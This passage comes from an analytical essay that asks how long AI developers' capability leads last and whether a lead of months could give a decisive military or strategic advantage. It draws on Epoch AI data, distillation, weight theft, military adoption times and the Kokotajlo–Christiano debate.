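A developer can stay ahead longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until its o1 overtook it, and o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts every higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference could be measurement error. Ignoring such small differences would make several leads somewhat longer.

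The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, shows how long a leader's capability stays scarce. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

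Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

A lag of this kind measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months older, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

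Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. These estimates may be too low. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, adds that the usual comparisons run models in simple harnesses, although developers train them to work in fuller ones such as Claude Code. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

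Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would make a year's lead worth at least ten ordinary years. The table shows several leads multiplied by ten. The last column shows by what factor military progress would have to speed up for each lead to equal 20 to 30 ordinary years.

| Lead | Length | Ordinary years, at ten times normal speed | Speed-up needed to equal the Coalition's lead |
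|---|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of the ECI | 7 weeks | 1.3 | 150 to 220 times |
| Closed over open-weight models | 4 months | 3.3 | 60 to 90 times |
| US over Chinese models, average | 7 months | 5.8 | 34 to 51 times |
| US over Chinese models, maximum | 14 months | 11.7 | 17 to 26 times |
| Aschenbrenner's longest case | 3 years | 30 | 7 to 10 times |

If military technology progressed at ten times its normal speed, a developer would need a lead of two or three years to match the Coalition's, and no developer has had a lead that long on the ECI. A lead of a few months could be decisive in war only if military progress were much faster than that, or if a much smaller technological gap than the Coalition's were enough.

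### How rivals catch up

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which nearly matched it on CyberGym but not on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. Nobody trains a leading model from scratch in sixteen days, so OpenAI must already have been working towards similar capabilities. Companies with comparable staff, chips and published research can build models with similar abilities without copying each other.

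Knowing that something works also helps competitors catch up. OpenAI announced its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and described its training method.

Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains their own model to produce similar answers. Because the stronger model already produces good answers, the weaker one can learn with far fewer failed attempts.

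DeepSeek tested distillation on its own models in 2025. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size by trial and error instead, it solved 47%. The distilled model came close to R1 but did not overtake it, even with full access to R1's written reasoning. A rival that distils a closed model usually sees much less, and the owner can close its accounts. The owner can also refuse to sell access, but then it gives up the income.

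A rival that steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, doesn't have to train the model itself. *Situational Awareness* distinguishes this from stealing algorithms, which a rival can use to train its own model. Aschenbrenner thought that within a few years the American lead in algorithms might be as useful as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that security at the American companies was so weak that China could simply steal the algorithms. Kokotajlo says that security experts at major AI companies have told him, "we're probably penetrated by the CCP already". This is weak evidence of how much anyone has stolen, because it is second-hand and he doesn't name the experts.

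Theft does more to close a gap in AI than in most weapons. Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of a bomb, but the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough suitable chips. But the stolen copy doesn't include later improvements, and a thief with fewer chips can run fewer copies, so the leader may keep an advantage in scale after losing its advantage in quality.

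### From capability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a capability can exist for a long time before it changes much. They studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Mistakes in such work do serious harm, so organisations are slow to trust anything new. If armed forces are as cautious, a rival has years to catch up before a better model makes any difference in the field.

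*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Some uses of AI have spread fast. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimate that one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, although ChatGPT did not exist four years earlier.

A person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but an army first has to buy equipment, rewrite procedures and train people. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for a paper they wrote for OpenAI, and many of those interviewed saw adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. War can also make armies less cautious than insurers or courts about adopting AI, because waiting is risky too.

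Slow adoption can reverse a lead. Suppose one country's best model is four months ahead of its rival's, but its army takes 24 months to put a new model to use and the rival's army takes 18. The rival's army then has the capability in service 22 months after the leading country develops it, two months before the leading country's own army does.

The Gulf War comparison leaves out the delay between getting a new system and using it well. The M1 tank entered service in 1980, and US units had been fighting mock battles at the National Training Center since the early 1980s. By 1991, the Coalition already had crews trained to use its better equipment. A four-month AI lead, by contrast, is the time between the release dates of two models. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for AI, which would compare the dates on which two armies put equally good systems to use.

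### Why a short lead could count for more

Software can reach all its users almost at once. If an army has 1,000 vehicles and its workshops can fit new sights to 20 a week, the work takes nearly a year. If the improvement is a better model for existing cameras and computers, the army can send it to every connected vehicle in a day. Any flaw in the new model spreads just as quickly, and an opponent who finds it can exploit it against every vehicle.

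One model can also improve many activities. Better thermal sights helped the Coalition's gunners but did nothing for its supply trucks. A better general model might help with target recognition, supply planning, code-breaking and weapon design at the same time. Small gains in each could add up to a large one, if models do that kind of work well.

Kokotajlo's argument about military technology assumes a gap he calls "small", "merely" 20 years by human standards. He imagines AI that designs only what human engineers could have designed in 20 years, but does it much sooner. Its owner might get rifles that aim and fire automatically, swarms of explosive drones, and much better ways to gather information and direct forces. He guesses a drone would cost about $10,000, so an army could buy 1,000 for the price of a tank. He expects better command and control to matter more than all the other technologies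 on his list combined.

He thinks such a gap might let a small group take over the world, although he considers persuasion and politics more likely routes than war. He is not a military expert, and says that if he became one he would probably delete a third of his list. He also accepts that a fight would be much closer if both sides had automatic rifles.

The gap he describes is in designs, but an army can only fight with what has been built. His drones are cheap individually, but a million of them would cost $10 billion and need factories, batteries and explosives. In a related criticism summarised in Epoch AI's newsletter, Epoch researchers Denain and Ho argue that predictions about what AI will invent often assume that capable models are enough, without seriously analysing how hard the inventions are to build. The 1991 war is another reason for caution, since Biddle's simulations suggest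 that a well-prepared opponent could have offset much of a larger gap.

### Opponents with nuclear weapons

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but the main rivals in AI have them. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome this deterrent. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

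Pruet and colleagues show how faster research could threaten submarines. If AI makes progress in submarine detection ten times as fast by 2030, the field would have advanced by a century by 2040. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one is first deployed, detection technology would be fifty years beyond what planners would expect at the end of its service life. The tenfold speed-up is assumed rather than forecast, and someone would still have to build the sensors and place them in the oceans.

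An attack on a nuclear force also has to be almost perfect. If a country has 20 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, it has only a 36% chance of destroying them all. At 99% each, the chance is 82%, which still leaves almost a one-in-five risk that some survive. An attacker might accept that risk if its missile defences were good enough, but nobody would have tested those defences in a nuclear war.

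### Hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo also argues that gradual progress can still produce a decisive lead. He assumes that AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial era, and that many projects share in it. In his model, every project can use all published innovations as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets has the most to work with, so it makes new discoveries slightly faster than any single rival and pulls further ahead, even if it doesn't innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

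He expected secrets to last long enough for this to happen, because companies and governments would still consist of people and so leaks and spying wouldn't become 10 to 100 times more frequent. In his example, a lead of a year shrinks to six months, which he thought would then be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At the speeds he assumed, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years.

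Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"), Kokotajlo (2021) explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up everywhere and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. The leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks to stay three years ahead.

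He compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a ramp to a motorway. If one starts three seconds earlier, it stays three seconds ahead while the distance between them grows. The same happens when each project relies entirely on its own ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

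However, a shorter lead in time isn't always a weaker one. When a reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas instead, Kokotajlo answered that it might. If so, a lead of 300 ideas gives about the same advantage whether the rival needs three years or four months to find them. But he can then no longer assume that a three-year lead will become as good as a 30-year one just because everyone speeds up.

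Christiano also objected to the idea that a leading project would hoard its inventions. Companies normally let others use their inventions because the money pays for further research, so a project that refused to sell would fall behind those that did. He also doubted that a few clever insights would decide the race. If computing power matters most, a project with more of it than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of world spending and be more like an alliance of states than a company.

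Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies can support an unprofitable project for years, as Alphabet did with DeepMind, and that a government could fund one through taxes. A company can also sell answers from its model without revealing how the model works, although customers may then try to distil it.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree less about states. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo thinks a company could also reach that position by gaining control of a government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it. For a war between states, the gap between American and Chinese models matters more than the seven weeks a model usually leads the ECI.

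### What acceleration does to a lead

If capability doubles every d months, a leader that is L months ahead is

2^(L/d)

times as capable as its follower. With a doubling time of four months, close to recent estimates for METR's time horizon, a four-month lead is a factor of 2 and a 12-month lead a factor of 8. Both factors stay the same for as long as the doubling time and the lead do. If the doubling time falls and the follower stays the same number of months behind, they increase.

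| Doubling time | 7-week lead | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 months | 1.7 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 month | 3 | 16 | 4,096 |

These factors measure the length of tasks that a model can complete, not its chance of winning a contest. The ECI rises by about the same number of points each year, and a four-month lead on it is only about five points.

If progress keeps accelerating, the gap between leader and follower widens mostly at the end. Suppose the leader's capability takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on, and the follower reaches each level four months later. The leader is 1.2 times as capable at the start, 1.7 times after 18 months, 3 times after 22 months, and 5 times after 23 months. Anyone who looked only at the first 18 months would think that a four-month lead hardly mattered. The formula reaches infinity after 24 months, so no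 real process could follow it that far.

The lead in months may change, though, depending on who gets the faster research. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, capability normally doubles every four months, and a new model makes research twice as fast.

| Who can use the new model for research | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Both sides at once | Stays at 2 times |
| The follower gets an equally good model four months later | Rises to 4 times, then stays there |
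| Only the leader | Reaches 16 times after a year and keeps growing |

In the first case, the follower needs only two months to reach the leader's present level. In the last case, the leader makes two years of progress in one year and ends up 16 months ahead, measured at the old rate of progress. A developer may therefore help its rivals keep up by selling its best model, and may widen its lead by using that model only for its own research.

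### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI progress has been faster since 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the estimate of the earlier pace might be wrong.

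A single increase in speed doesn't show that AI is accelerating its own development. This one roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A new method could raise the pace once without making it keep rising. If better models were speeding up research more and more, the highest ECI score should have risen faster and faster, but it has risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024.

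By contrast, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own index have risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025. That index includes unreleased models, so it could show a speed-up that the public ECI misses. But METR has doubts about the figure, which also doesn't distinguish AI's contribution from other causes, such as more computing power.

AI can do much of the work of research far faster than people without speeding up research as a whole by nearly as much. If it does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time, research would go only five times as fast. Large experiments also take computing power, and good ideas may get harder to find.

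Two tests Epoch AI described in July 2026 suggest models are better at some parts of research than others. In MirrorCode, models can work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model scored 56%. In EBR-bench, models play the same complicated board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience. Researchers constantly have to learn from experience, so a model that can't may need people to decide what to try next.

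The public evidence therefore fits a step up in 2024 better than continuing acceleration. It reveals little about how much the leading companies gain from models they haven't released, which is where a widening lead would probably start.

### How long does a lead have to last?

A lead can be useful even if it is shorter than the time it takes to build new weapons. If both sides take two years to turn a new capability into equipment, and one gets the capability four months before the other, it will be the only side with the equipment for four months. In that time it has to produce enough to matter and then use it.

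A leader's real opportunity could be shorter or longer than its lead. A follower that sees the new weapon may find a defence that doesn't require matching it, as the Iraqis might have done by digging in better. A leader with more factories can gain time by producing equipment faster than its rival. Past cases give a rough idea of how long each kind of advantage takes to build or use.

| What the leader needs | Example | Time |
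|---|---|---|
| Use of forces that already exist | Removing the Taliban from power in 2001 | About 2 months |
| Territory | Capturing Tenochtitlan | 2 years |
| Enough new weapons to dominate | The US nuclear arsenal after 1945 | More than 4 years |
| Trained forces with new equipment | US tank forces from 1980 to the Gulf War | About 10 years |
| Lasting control of a population | Spain in Peru | 40 years |

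Some of these times were longer than they had to be. The United States chose to build bombs slowly after 1945, and its tank crews might have been ready well before 1991. AI could shorten design and production further, but it would probably do less to shorten the time it takes to train soldiers or win over a population.

If these cases are a guide, a lead of a few months could be enough for an attack with software or forces already in place. Fielding new equipment in large numbers would probably require a lead of at least a year or two, and reorganising an army or gaining lasting control of territory would probably take several years more. AI leads have been long enough for the fastest of these uses, but too short to build the kind of advantage the Coalition had by 1991.

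Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends largely on the uses of AI that take the least time. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an opponent's forces by hacking them, before the attacker had built much new equipment. But the victim could repair its networks, and weapons that don't depend on them would still work. To make the result last, the attacker would have to use its existing forces to destroy or occupy something while the victim's systems were down.
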